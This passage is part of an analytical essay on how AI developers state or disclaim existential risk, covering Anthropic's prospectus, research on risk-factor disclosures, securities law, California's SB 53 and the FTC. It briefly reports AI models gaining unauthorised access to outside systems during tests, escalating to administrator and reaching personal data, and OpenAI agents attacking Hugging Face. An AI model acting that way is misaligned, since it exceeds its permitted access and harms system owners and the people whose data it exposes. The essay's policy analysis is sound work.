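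There is a reasonable case for restraint. Legislators will not pass a law at the urging of a researcher they dismiss as a crank, so a measured warning that they believe may do more good than a blunt one. Whether Coxon or the executives have the better strategy therefore depends on how audiences react to blunt warnings. But restraint also gives listeners a less accurate idea of what the speaker thinks, without their consent.

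Some critics want Anthropic itself, not just its staff, to speak about the risk. When Hubinger, who posts on LessWrong as evhub, invited suggestions about what Anthropic should do, one reader answered that it should "state openly and clearly" that the present path to AGI poses an unacceptable existential risk, and should ask policymakers to stop, delay or hinder AGI's development. That would be a full endorsement by the company and a much stronger claim than Hubinger's, since two people can agree on a 10% risk and disagree about whether the benefits justify it.

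### Should Anthropic publish an estimate?

Anthropic could answer that its staff disagree, which is credible because it admitted in August that it had no consensus. If it adopted Hubinger's figure, it would misrepresent colleagues who think the risk is much lower or much higher. That is a reason not to give a single company number, but Anthropic could still publish a range.

Anthropic could also argue that employees should be free to speak for themselves. If reporters and courts treated every post by a team leader as the company's position, the company would start reviewing posts in advance, and it probably would not have approved Hubinger's. The public would then have seen another company statement about benefits and risks instead of an expert's honest estimate. This is a good reason to respect disclaimers like Marks's.

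However, employees' personal statements are a limited substitute for statements from the company. Hubinger told the people answering his request on LessWrong that he probably wouldn't reply, "to avoid revealing anything private". An employee who shares his beliefs freely may still have to withhold the evidence behind them, which the company could choose to release. The employees who post are also unlikely to be typical, since those with the strongest views have the most reason to speak.

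The Next Web rightly cautioned that subjective probabilities for unprecedented events "are not measurements". A figure with Anthropic's name on it would look more like a measurement than a figure in a post on X, and people would probably repeat it as a laboratory's finding.

Yet Anthropic's August report already estimates the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, in which someone makes and uses a new biological weapon far worse than Covid-19. According to Mowshowitz, the company put the chance that a given possible attacker tries to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that a completed weapon is then used, on purpose or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. For ten possible attackers, the risk per decade ranges from 1 in 20,000 using the lowest figures to 1 in 50 using the highest (10 × 10% × 10% × 20%), which matches the range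 Mowshowitz reports.

The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the estimate is very rough. An estimate of extinction from superintelligence would have to be rougher still, because history offers some guide to weapons programmes and none to superintelligence. But Anthropic published each step, so Mowshowitz could say which ones he disputed, whereas critics of Hubinger's estimate have only the final number to dispute. Mowshowitz thought that countries would be much more likely to attempt such a weapon if they expected to succeed, and that the figure for accidental release did not account for how often accidents have happened.

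## Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026

On 26 October, seven weeks after Hubinger put the risk of extinction at more than 10%, Anthropic (2026) made public its prospectus, in which it had to tell investors what could go wrong. It had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June.

Commentators had wondered how the company would handle catastrophic risk. In September Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor" and tried drafting such a disclosure. A commentary on the website The State of AI argued that existential risk had so far been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", but that the company's officers and directors would have to sign the filing.

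### Who holds the concern

In the passage that made headlines, Anthropic reported that people "within our organization" and "other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants" had raised concerns about existential risk. It did not write that it might end civilisation. The word "other" suggests that the worried people inside Anthropic are researchers too. The passage does not mention that Anthropic's chief executive, its president and several more of its co-founders had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

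Anthropic only reports the concern in this passage. But companies list risk factors because they think investors should consider them, so Anthropic implied that it did not find the concern absurd.

Writing in Fortune, Nolan kept close to the prospectus's wording, reporting that Anthropic acknowledged the concern exists even "within our organization". The Straits Times dropped the attribution in its headline for a Reuters report, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), as did Bloomberg in *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026). Both headlines are defensible, because telling investors about a danger is a kind of warning, but someone who read only the headlines would probably think Anthropic had stated its own belief.

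Elsewhere in the prospectus the company was more direct. The table compares six passages that ABC News and Nolan quoted.

| Subject | Anthropic's wording | What Anthropic accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic or existential risks | "Concerns have been raised" | People have this concern |
| AI systems acting harmfully at scale | "There is a risk that such systems could" | This could happen |
| AI concentrating power and wealth | AI "has the potential to" do this | This could happen |
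| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Its most capable models "have demonstrated" relevant capabilities | Its own products can already do things that might help |
| Safeguards | They "are incomplete" | Its protections have gaps |
| AI transforming every sector of the economy | "We believe" it will | The forecast is the company's own |

Anthropic took the least responsibility for the most serious claim. Part of the reason, as with the companies' blog posts, is that there is better evidence about capabilities. But nobody has measured how far AI will transform the economy either, and Anthropic still wrote "we believe" when predicting a change greater than those brought by industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet.

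Mowshowitz concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

### How harm to people becomes harm to the business

Risk factors cover losses to investors, so injuries to other people appear in them as a cause of business losses.

In a passage that Ortutay quoted, Anthropic wrote that a serious accident with any frontier AI, even a competitor's, could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry, public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". The company was describing its own potential loss, so it did not need to say who would be hurt.

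In another passage, Anthropic says that when models help to build their successors, a flaw could pass from one version of Claude to the next, growing and becoming hard to detect. The harm Anthropic describes is that it might be less able to deploy its most advanced models. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a blog post that quotes the passage, paraphrases it as saying that the models "could go KABOOM". The actual worry is almost the opposite, since a flaw that spreads unnoticed could do damage for years.

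According to Nolan, Anthropic also wrote that "no single insurer" might be able to cover the losses after a catastrophe, and "potentially" not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate". This comes closer than the other two to conveying the scale of the harm, but it still describes only the harm to the company.

Suppose Tarn, a hypothetical AI developer, is worth $100 billion and has $5 billion of insurance, and one of its models causes $1 trillion of damage. Tarn's shareholders can lose at most their $100 billion, because they are not personally liable for the company's debts. At least $895 billion of the damage would fall on other people. An investor deciding whether to buy Tarn's shares can ignore that $895 billion, even though it is most of what matters to everyone else.

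In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argued that railway manias led to the creation of the prospectus, and that AI needs a second prospectus covering risks to the public. Anthropic's August risk report is already similar, although it concentrates on a few dangers and the company chose what to assess.

Human extinction is especially awkward to express as a business risk. Customers, regulators and insurers would all be gone, and so would the shareholders.

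According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself), and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Investors could therefore lose money if the company fails at recursive self-improvement or if it succeeds too quickly. Listing both risks is normal in a prospectus, but it leaves readers unable to tell which outcome Anthropic fears more.

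Anthropic listed its own outspoken position on AI safety as a risk that could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The company had some reason to expect this, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. This gives Anthropic a motive to sound less worried than it is, and is also evidence that talking about safety can lose a company business as well as attract it.

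### The founders' letter

The prospectus includes a letter to prospective shareholders from Anthropic's founders. They wrote that anything as powerful as AI can be used for ill as well as good, and that they had started the company largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

The risk factors describe the danger of AI as a reason the shares might lose value. The founders treat it as a reason for the company to exist, and Ortutay observed that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. The more seriously investors take the danger, the more valuable a careful developer seems, but the more reason they have to fear an accident.

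"Dangers" is also a mild word for people to use when most of them had signed a statement about extinction three years earlier. It covers everything from fraud to the end of humanity, so an investor who had never heard of p(doom) could read the letter without alarm, and a researcher who feared extinction would have no reason to object to the phrase. This resembles the technique Eisenberg described, though founders' letters are rarely the place for precise forecasts, and this one had to represent several people's views.

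Anthropic openly expected to profit from its reputation for care. According to The Straits Times, it believed that building reliable and secure AI was a collective responsibility "and that the market will reward it". It also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and did not disclose the amount.

### How unusual the warnings are

Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document, or 28%. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them. In the version of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September, the risks took up about 80 pages and the description of the business 48.

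Mills compared the length of Anthropic's risk factors (69,800 words) with that of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum's (50,400) and Meta's (15,600). She called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes".

The length of a risk section is a poor measure of how dangerous a company thinks its technology is. Quantinuum's was more than three times as long as Meta's, although nobody thought its computers might cause human extinction. Companies have tended to write longer risk sections since Meta went public in 2012. SpaceX is a better comparison, and Elon Musk, who runs it, has called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, but its risk section was less than half as long as Anthropic's.

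The sentence about existential risk takes up 61 of the 69,800 words in the risk factors section. The rest covers matters such as computing contracts, data centres, key staff and Dario Amodei's reputation. The section is 93 pages long, and the regulator's rules require a summary when risk factors exceed 15 pages.

### Whether risk factors tell investors anything

Lawyers have an obvious reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus. Many investors assume the result is boilerplate, and researchers have tested that assumption.

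US companies have had to list risk factors in their annual reports since 2005. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, Campbell et al. (2014) counted words in these reports associated with five kinds of risk, including lawsuits and tax, and compared the counts with measures of each company's existing risk. Riskier companies wrote more about risk and gave more space to the kinds they faced. The disclosures were also related to how the companies' shares behaved afterwards, which suggests that investors used the information.

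*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with the reports the same companies had filed a year earlier. An investor who bought shares in the companies that had changed their wording least, and bet against those that had changed it most, would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models predict. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Share prices did not react when the reports came out, which suggests that investors had missed the changes.

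Both studies concern companies that were already public, whereas *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (Hanley and Hoberg, 2010) examines companies going public. It divides each prospectus into standard content, which resembled other recent prospectuses and earlier ones from the same industry, and content specific to the company. Companies whose prospectuses had more company-specific content set offer prices closer to what the market then paid.

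By that measure, Anthropic's sentence about existential risk is informative, because earlier companies had not written anything like it. But Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* presented it as a precedent for other AI companies, and OpenAI is preparing its own listing. If every developer copies the sentence, investors will learn about as little from it as from a warning that competition is intense.

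Anthropic's existential warning does worse on a test of specificity. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how often companies mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts. They found that investors reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors. The warning has no such details. The company was more specific when it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials and reached somebody's personal information. An investor can learn far more from that passage, although it describes much smaller harms.

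*Lazy Prices* suggests comparing the sentence about existential risk with the wording in later filings. Anthropic will have to file an annual report in 2027. If "concerns have been raised" has become "we believe" by then, or has disappeared, the change would reveal more than the sentence does now. Researchers can also compare the prospectus with its confidential drafts, which companies have to publish before they start marketing shares. The drafts should show whether "within our organization" was there in June or was added after Hubinger's post.

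None of this research can establish whether a warning about extinction is accurate, because the studies compare risk factors with share prices, profits and bankruptcies, for which there is new data every year.

### Endorsement or self-protection?

The prospectus is arguably the firmest endorsement of claims about catastrophic risk that any AI company has made. Anthropic's officers and directors signed it, so it is more than one employee's opinion.

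All of that makes the prospectus authoritative, but on existential risk it only reports other people's concerns. Anthropic had gone further in its August risk report, where it gave as its own judgement that impacts as grave as humanity losing control over civilisation were "at least plausible" under certain conditions. The prospectus therefore endorses the concern less strongly than the risk report does, although it is the more formal document.

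Anthropic told investors as a fact that its best models have capabilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. That passage is a better source to quote for the company's official position on catastrophic risk than the famous one.

DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) argued instead that the warning is defensive, included because securities law makes companies tell buyers what could go wrong. But SpaceX and Meta sold shares under the same law, and by Mills's account neither went to such extremes, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

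Anthropic's position was different because its chief executive and researchers had been talking about catastrophe in public. If a disaster, or even a scare, had later caused the share price to fall, investors could have cited Hubinger's post and asked why the prospectus had left out such concerns. Reporting that these concerns exist "within our organization" addresses that problem because it discloses what staff have said without conceding that they are right.

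Risk factors written to protect a company from lawsuits can still be informative. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) studies risk factors from before and after they became compulsory in annual reports. While they were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more of them, revised them more and wrote them more readably, which suggests that fear of lawsuits improved the information investors received.

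Self-protection better explains why the prospectus reported concern among Anthropic's staff without saying that they disagreed about the odds, though outsiders cannot see how the company drafted it. The wording could be innocent, since Anthropic had admitted in August that it had no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were, and a company whose staff disagree can truthfully report that some of them are worried. But telling investors about the disagreement would have been just as truthful and more useful to them.

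The August report and the prospectus appeared within eleven weeks of each other, so comparing them is a fair test of whether Anthropic's candour depends on its readers. Anthropic used graver language in the technical report than in the prospectus, where it wrote more distantly for investors. Farrell and Gibbons' model would predict such a difference if the company wanted investors calm. Ordinary caution by securities lawyers would also produce one, and both could have contributed.

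### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety organised it. Anthropic's leaders had signed the center's extinction statement in 2023, and Igor Babuschkin, Bill McKibben and David Krueger signed both statements.

The new statement is three sentences long. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet "races to build ...". They say the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

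The signatories are an odd group. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists AI safety researchers, ethicists, supporters of open-source AI, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The signatories include the physicist Max Tegmark; Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos; and Steven Pinker, the psychologist behind the theory of indirect speech. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

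The signatories could agree on the statement because it does not say whether Anthropic's warnings are true. People who think self-improving AI may kill everyone can object that Anthropic is building it, while people who think the fear is overblown can object that Anthropic profits from spreading it. The statement also leaves out extinction and uses warnings that Anthropic made in its own name, so the company cannot answer that they were the opinions of employees. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that AI could concentrate power, and in June that self-improvement "might increase the risks" of humans losing control. The statement slightly strengthens the June warning by saying that AI "could" escape human control.

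Some of the accusations are better supported than others. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), emphasised the gap between the company's safety branding and its work on self-improving AI. Constantin reported the more pointed charge that Anthropic pitches this work to investors as a core advantage, and Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports that charge. Whether this amounts to hypocrisy depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped. A company could fear the technology and still try to build it first if less careful rivals would build the same systems at about the same time. Otherwise, its warnings count against its own business plan.

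The accusation about safety pledges refers to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally, though people can disagree about whether the policy as a whole became weaker. The evidence on lobbying is mixed, because the leaked draft bill that Mowshowitz criticised came before Amodei publicly supported letting states go further than federal law.

"Not a safe AI company" could mean that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors, or that no company racing towards superintelligence is safe. The introduction to the statement suggests the second meaning, since it describes Anthropic "and its rivals" as racing and singles Anthropic out for how it portrays itself, but a headline writer could easily choose the first.

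The accusation that Anthropic uses safety as a brand is hard to deny if taken literally. The company told investors it expected the market to reward secure AI, and Amodei later wrote that responsible practices had helped it recruit. A carmaker does the same when it advertises its crash-test results, and people don't mind if the results are good. The real dispute is over whether Anthropic's safety work matches the danger it describes. Anthropic had already given its general defence in the prospectus, where it argued that frontier companies "must invest in safety and alignment". Neither that argument nor its September statement about safeguards answers critics who think it is moving too fast.

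### What the share price cannot show

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they ended their first day of trading, 19 November, at $97.17, up 17%. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported that critics expected public ownership to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. DMNews wrote in its headline that investors had read the warning and bought $81 billion of the company "anyway".

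Investors who bought the shares may still have believed the warning. Suppose two investors both think a share will be worth $100 in a year if humanity survives, and each can either buy one or keep $83 in cash. The first sees no chance of extinction, so she compares $100 with $83. The second puts the chance at 10% and assumes that extinction would make both the share and the cash worthless, so he compares $90 with $74.70. Both find the share about 20% better and buy it, so no one can tell from the price which of them is right or which kind of investor is more common.

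The risk of a lesser catastrophe could affect the price, because an accident that didn't destroy the economy might still lead to lawsuits, strict regulation and lost customers. But nobody can tell how much of the price reflects fear of an accident.

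## Accountability: when a statement counts as the company's own

In the US, securities law, California's AI law and consumer-protection law each use a different test for whether a company is responsible for a statement. All three deal better with false reassurance than with warnings a company has never adopted. For example, if Anthropic's prospectus misled investors, they can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. They could not sue on that basis over Hubinger's post on X, although the post made the more serious claim.

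### When an honest opinion misleads investors

A prospectus is part of a company's registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that underwrote the sale if that statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or omitted a material fact and so made another statement misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

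A probability of human extinction is an opinion. The leading case on opinions in registration statements is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, used the words "we believe" when it told investors that its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued the company.

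The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, even if it proves wrong. In its example, a chief executive states that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival launched a higher-resolution model last month, her statement is false, even if she hadn't heard about it. If she had said "I believe" they have the highest resolution, her statement would still be true. She would be liable only if she didn't believe it, or if she supported it with a false factual claim, such as that the televisions use a patented technology when they don't.

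But a sincere opinion can mislead because of what the company leaves out. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" expect some legal inquiry behind it, so a company that never consulted a lawyer, or ignored its lawyers' contrary advice, could be liable. A company does not have to disclose every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's reservations about a practice that six senior lawyers approved. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had omitted something more serious, such as one lawyer's warning that a contract carried a "heightened risk".

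*Omnicare* concerned a company's stated opinion that it was obeying the law, so applying it to AI catastrophes takes some guesswork. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical AI developer, tells investors, "We believe the chance of a catastrophe is remote." Leaving out its safety researchers' disagreement would probably mislead investors if six of the seven senior researchers put the chance above 10%, but probably not if only one did.

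The Court also observed that a specific opinion suggests a more detailed investigation than a vague one. If a company writes "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse", investors will assume that someone counted them, which they wouldn't if it wrote that it had enough to meet demand. By the same reasoning, "more than 10%" suggests a more detailed investigation than "could be catastrophic", so lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer phrase.

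However, the Court said companies can avoid this problem if they explain the basis for an opinion or "make clear the real tentativeness" of it. Tarn could write, "We believe the chance exceeds 10%, but this is our senior researchers' guess and no data supports a precise figure." If that was true, Tarn would face little risk of liability under section 11, however events turned out. The risk of being wrong is therefore a weak legal reason for a company never to state its belief. Tarn's lawyers probably have more reason to worry about the statement being right, because victims of a disaster could quote it as evidence that the company had foreseen the harm.

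Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with only part of the decision, thought investors already understood from "I believe" that the speaker was unsure. He mocked the idea that companies would have to write "In my highly tentative estimation". In his view, an opinion implies only that the speaker holds it and thinks its basis is good enough. Under that rule, Tarn could have given its honest figure without the explanation.

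Anthropic's statement that "concerns have been raised" is a report, not an opinion, so investors could challenge it only by showing that nobody had raised concerns or that Anthropic had left out something important about them.

### Boasts, forecasts and share sales

Courts often treat vague praise, such as "the best service in town", as puffery, a boast that no reasonable buyer would rely on. In *Omnicare* the Supreme Court mentioned puffery only in passing, contrasting it with "a determinate, verifiable statement". Anthropic's September claim to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" falls between the two. A claim that an outside laboratory had tested those safeguards would be much easier to check, and therefore easier to sue over. Vague wording therefore protects a company when it boasts about safety as well as when it warns of danger.

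Congress has given companies extra protection for some predictions. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, private plaintiffs cannot win damages over a prediction if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the person responsible knew it was false or misleading. But the protection covers only companies that already file regular reports with the securities regulator, and it excludes anything said in connection with an initial public offering. It therefore didn't cover the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus and wouldn't cover those in OpenAI's.

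"Forward-looking" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English. It covers financial projections, management's plans for the business, future economic performance and the assumptions behind these. A plan to delay training a model would qualify, but a forecast that AI will kill everyone probably would not, unless the company's business plan depended on it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote in guidance published in the Federal Register (2008) that a company registering a share sale must consider the law on share offers in all its public communications, including its website. Almost anything that makes the company sound attractive to investors might look like an improper offer, so a cautious lawyer will recommend bland answers.

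These limits may partly explain Anthropic's mild reply to Hubinger's post, but the company still described grave risks in its August report, which also came after its confidential filing.

### Links, essays and "individual" employees

The SEC's 2008 guidance also covers companies that link to somebody else's claims. It addresses companies that already file regular reports, a group that has included Anthropic only since its listing and does not yet include OpenAI. The guidance interprets the general ban on securities fraud. Unlike section 11, that ban requires proof that the speaker was at fault, for example by knowing that a statement was false.

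A company can become responsible for outside material in two ways. It is "entangled" with material it helped prepare, and it has "adopted" material it later endorsed, explicitly or by implication. To judge implied endorsement, the SEC asks whether the link and its context "create a reasonable inference" that the company approves.

The more selectively a company links to outside material, the stronger the inference that it agrees with that material. A page headed "Recent News Articles" that links to both good and bad coverage doesn't suggest that the company endorses any particular article. If a company links to the only favourable analyst's report and leaves out all the unfavourable ones, readers can infer that it agrees with the report, even if a notice tells them they are leaving its website. A disclaimer alone won't protect a company that links to something it knows to be false. A link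 in a legally required filing always counts as adoption of the linked material.

By this standard, Lehane went some way towards adopting Pachocki's essay for OpenAI when he cited it in support of new laws. The SEC gives the example of a company that presents linked material as support for its own assertion. It does not explain whether citing a long document for one point adopts the rest of it, and Lehane's post left this unclear too.

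The entanglement rule awkwardly gives a company that wants to avoid responsibility for its researchers' posts a reason not to edit them for accuracy. Anthropic's communications staff saw Carlsmith's essay before he published it, which is slight involvement, but a company that edits a post moves closer to being responsible for it.

The SEC has said that employees who represent a company on blogs and online forums cannot avoid their legal responsibilities there "by purporting to speak in their 'individual' capacities". Whether someone is representing the company depends on the circumstances, and a disclaimer alone does not decide it. Marks's note that he was writing in a personal capacity was believable because he runs a research team and was not announcing anything for Anthropic. The same note would have done little to separate Amodei's announcement of a training delay from the company, even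 though he made it on his own website.

In a footnote, the SEC added that a disclosure can be misleading if the important part is "buried", for example in an appendix. A company that reassures readers on its home page can't necessarily rely on a warning on page 150 of a technical report.

### California's ban on misleading statements

California's legislature wrote SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, specifically about catastrophic risk. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of these ways:

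- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is far below extinction, but some outcomes that AI executives fear are outside the definition. If people gradually handed control of their economy and government to AI systems until they could no longer take it back, there might be no single incident to count.

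SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their own frontier models, or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead people about whether they are following their published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still break it.

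The ban covers a developer's statements about risk from "its frontier models." Anthropic's August rating of the risk from its present models as "low" was plainly such a statement. Hubinger's estimate was about superintelligence that any developer might build in the next ten years, so the ban might not have applied even if Anthropic had adopted his figure. The ban therefore does more to discourage false comfort about today's models than to regulate what companies predict about future ones.

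SB 53's penalties are small. A large developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the law sets none for smaller developers that break the ban. Late amendments weakened the bill. They added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a similar analysis for the California Legislature.

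It is unclear whether California has penalised anyone under the ban. The law's reporting rules did not cover the best-known incident of its first year, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computers (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack hurt nobody. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

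New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check it. The paper argues that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents. Until California has both, the Attorney General will often depend on a company's own records to prove that the company misled the public.

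### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer-protection law, including its ban on deceptive business practices. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating both companies, as previously undisclosed security incidents were coming to light. Two weeks later the agency ordered them to hand over documents, as *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) revealed.

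Each order ran to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises Curi's story. The FTC wanted marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards, and it planned to make senior executives testify about their products. The orders are meant to gather evidence and do not show that either company broke the law.

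The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew. An extinction warning could be evidence against a reassuring advertisement, though the warning itself is not an obvious target because it is unlikely to deceive anyone into buying a chatbot. If a company promised customers that its AI was under control while the head of its alignment team was posting that there was no plan for controlling later systems, investigators would want to know what each of them meant, and the company might have to explain the post even if it was not responsible for it.

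### One sentence in four places

In this example, a safety researcher at Tarn sincerely believes the sentence "There is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone." Tarn is already publicly traded, has annual revenue of $2 billion and is subject to SB 53. The table shows roughly how the rules would apply to the sentence in four places. The prospectus entry assumes that Tarn published the sentence when it first sold its shares.

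| Where the sentence appears | Whose statement it is | Tarn's main legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's personal post | The researcher's, unless she was representing Tarn | Little, though lawyers could cite the post as evidence of what Tarn's staff knew |
| A Tarn blog post that links to it | Tarn's, if the context implies approval | Securities fraud, if Tarn knew the figure was false or was reckless about it |
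| Tarn's safety framework | Tarn's | An SB 53 penalty, if the statement is misleading about Tarn's own models and was unreasonable or made in bad faith |
| Tarn's prospectus | Tarn's, and its directors can be liable too | A lawsuit from investors, who need not prove intent |

In the second case, whether Tarn has adopted the claim depends on the words around the link. "One of our researchers has estimated the risk of extinction" reports only that she made an estimate. "As our researcher shows, governments must act now" uses her estimate to support Tarn's own argument, so a reader could reasonably conclude that Tarn accepts it. If Tarn linked to estimates from five employees that ranged from almost zero to 50%, it would be hard to claim that Tarn had adopted any of them.

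If the sentence appeared in the framework, it would certainly count as Tarn's own statement, but it might have little effect. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then to do what it described. It does not set a maximum level of risk, so Tarn could publish an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction and keep training models, provided it followed its own procedures. Tarn could also argue that the sentence is about AI in general and not about its own models.

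Tarn would be safer if its prospectus said "We believe there is a more than 10% chance" rather than "There is a more than 10% chance", which looks like a finding that investors might expect data to support. Adding "we believe" makes the statement an opinion, which would stay true under *Omnicare* for as long as Tarn believed it. The wording that most clearly endorses the claim is therefore also easier to defend in court. But if Tarn's directors disagree, it is unclear what Tarn believes, and *Omnicare* is little help because nobody in that case disputed that the company was sincere.

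Investors have little reason to sue over the sentence in any of these places, because someone who buys shares after reading an exaggerated warning has probably paid too little for them. Investors are much more likely to sue over a reassurance that contradicts the warning. If Tarn's framework put the chance of extinction above 10% while its prospectus called catastrophic risk "remote", a lawyer could use the framework to challenge the prospectus. If the estimate appeared only in the researcher's post, Tarn could reply that she was speaking for herself.

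### Checking conduct against a published rule

Most accountability for these claims happens outside court, when journalists, employees, customers or legislators compare what a company promised with what it did. They can do this with a published safety framework. Suppose Tarn's framework says, "If a model can carry out an expert-level cyberattack in our tests, we will not release it until an outside laboratory has approved its safeguards." Anyone can then ask for the test result, the release date and the laboratory's report. If Tarn released such a model before the laboratory approved its safeguards, it broke its rule, regardless of what its executives privately feared.

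A belief that the company hasn't endorsed doesn't allow this kind of test. If Tarn trained a model ten times as powerful the day after its researcher's post, it would not have contradicted itself, because it never accepted her estimate. The researcher would find it harder to explain why she still worked there.

An endorsed belief falls between the two. It doesn't require Tarn to do anything in particular, but it lets outsiders ask whether Tarn's behaviour is consistent with it. If Tarn had told the public that it put the chance of extinction above 10%, a senator could ask why it spent so little on safety research or why its lobbyists opposed inspections. Tarn might have good answers, but it could not dismiss the estimate as one employee's opinion.

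Companies can still change their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and critics could identify exactly what it had removed because the earlier version was public. SB 53 allows such changes, but a large developer that makes a material one must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

A more basic weakness of frameworks is that companies write their own tests and can word them so vaguely that they cannot fail. Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail California should require among the questions important to the law's success. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but those summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The public would therefore know least about the systems that most worry researchers like Hubinger,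 because recursive self-improvement would take place mostly inside companies.

### Would stricter rules silence staff?

One way to close the gap is to attribute more statements to companies. For example, a law could presume that anything a team leader publishes about catastrophic risk is the company's view unless the company publicly rejects it. The obvious objection, as with Hubinger's post, is that companies would stop their staff from speaking.

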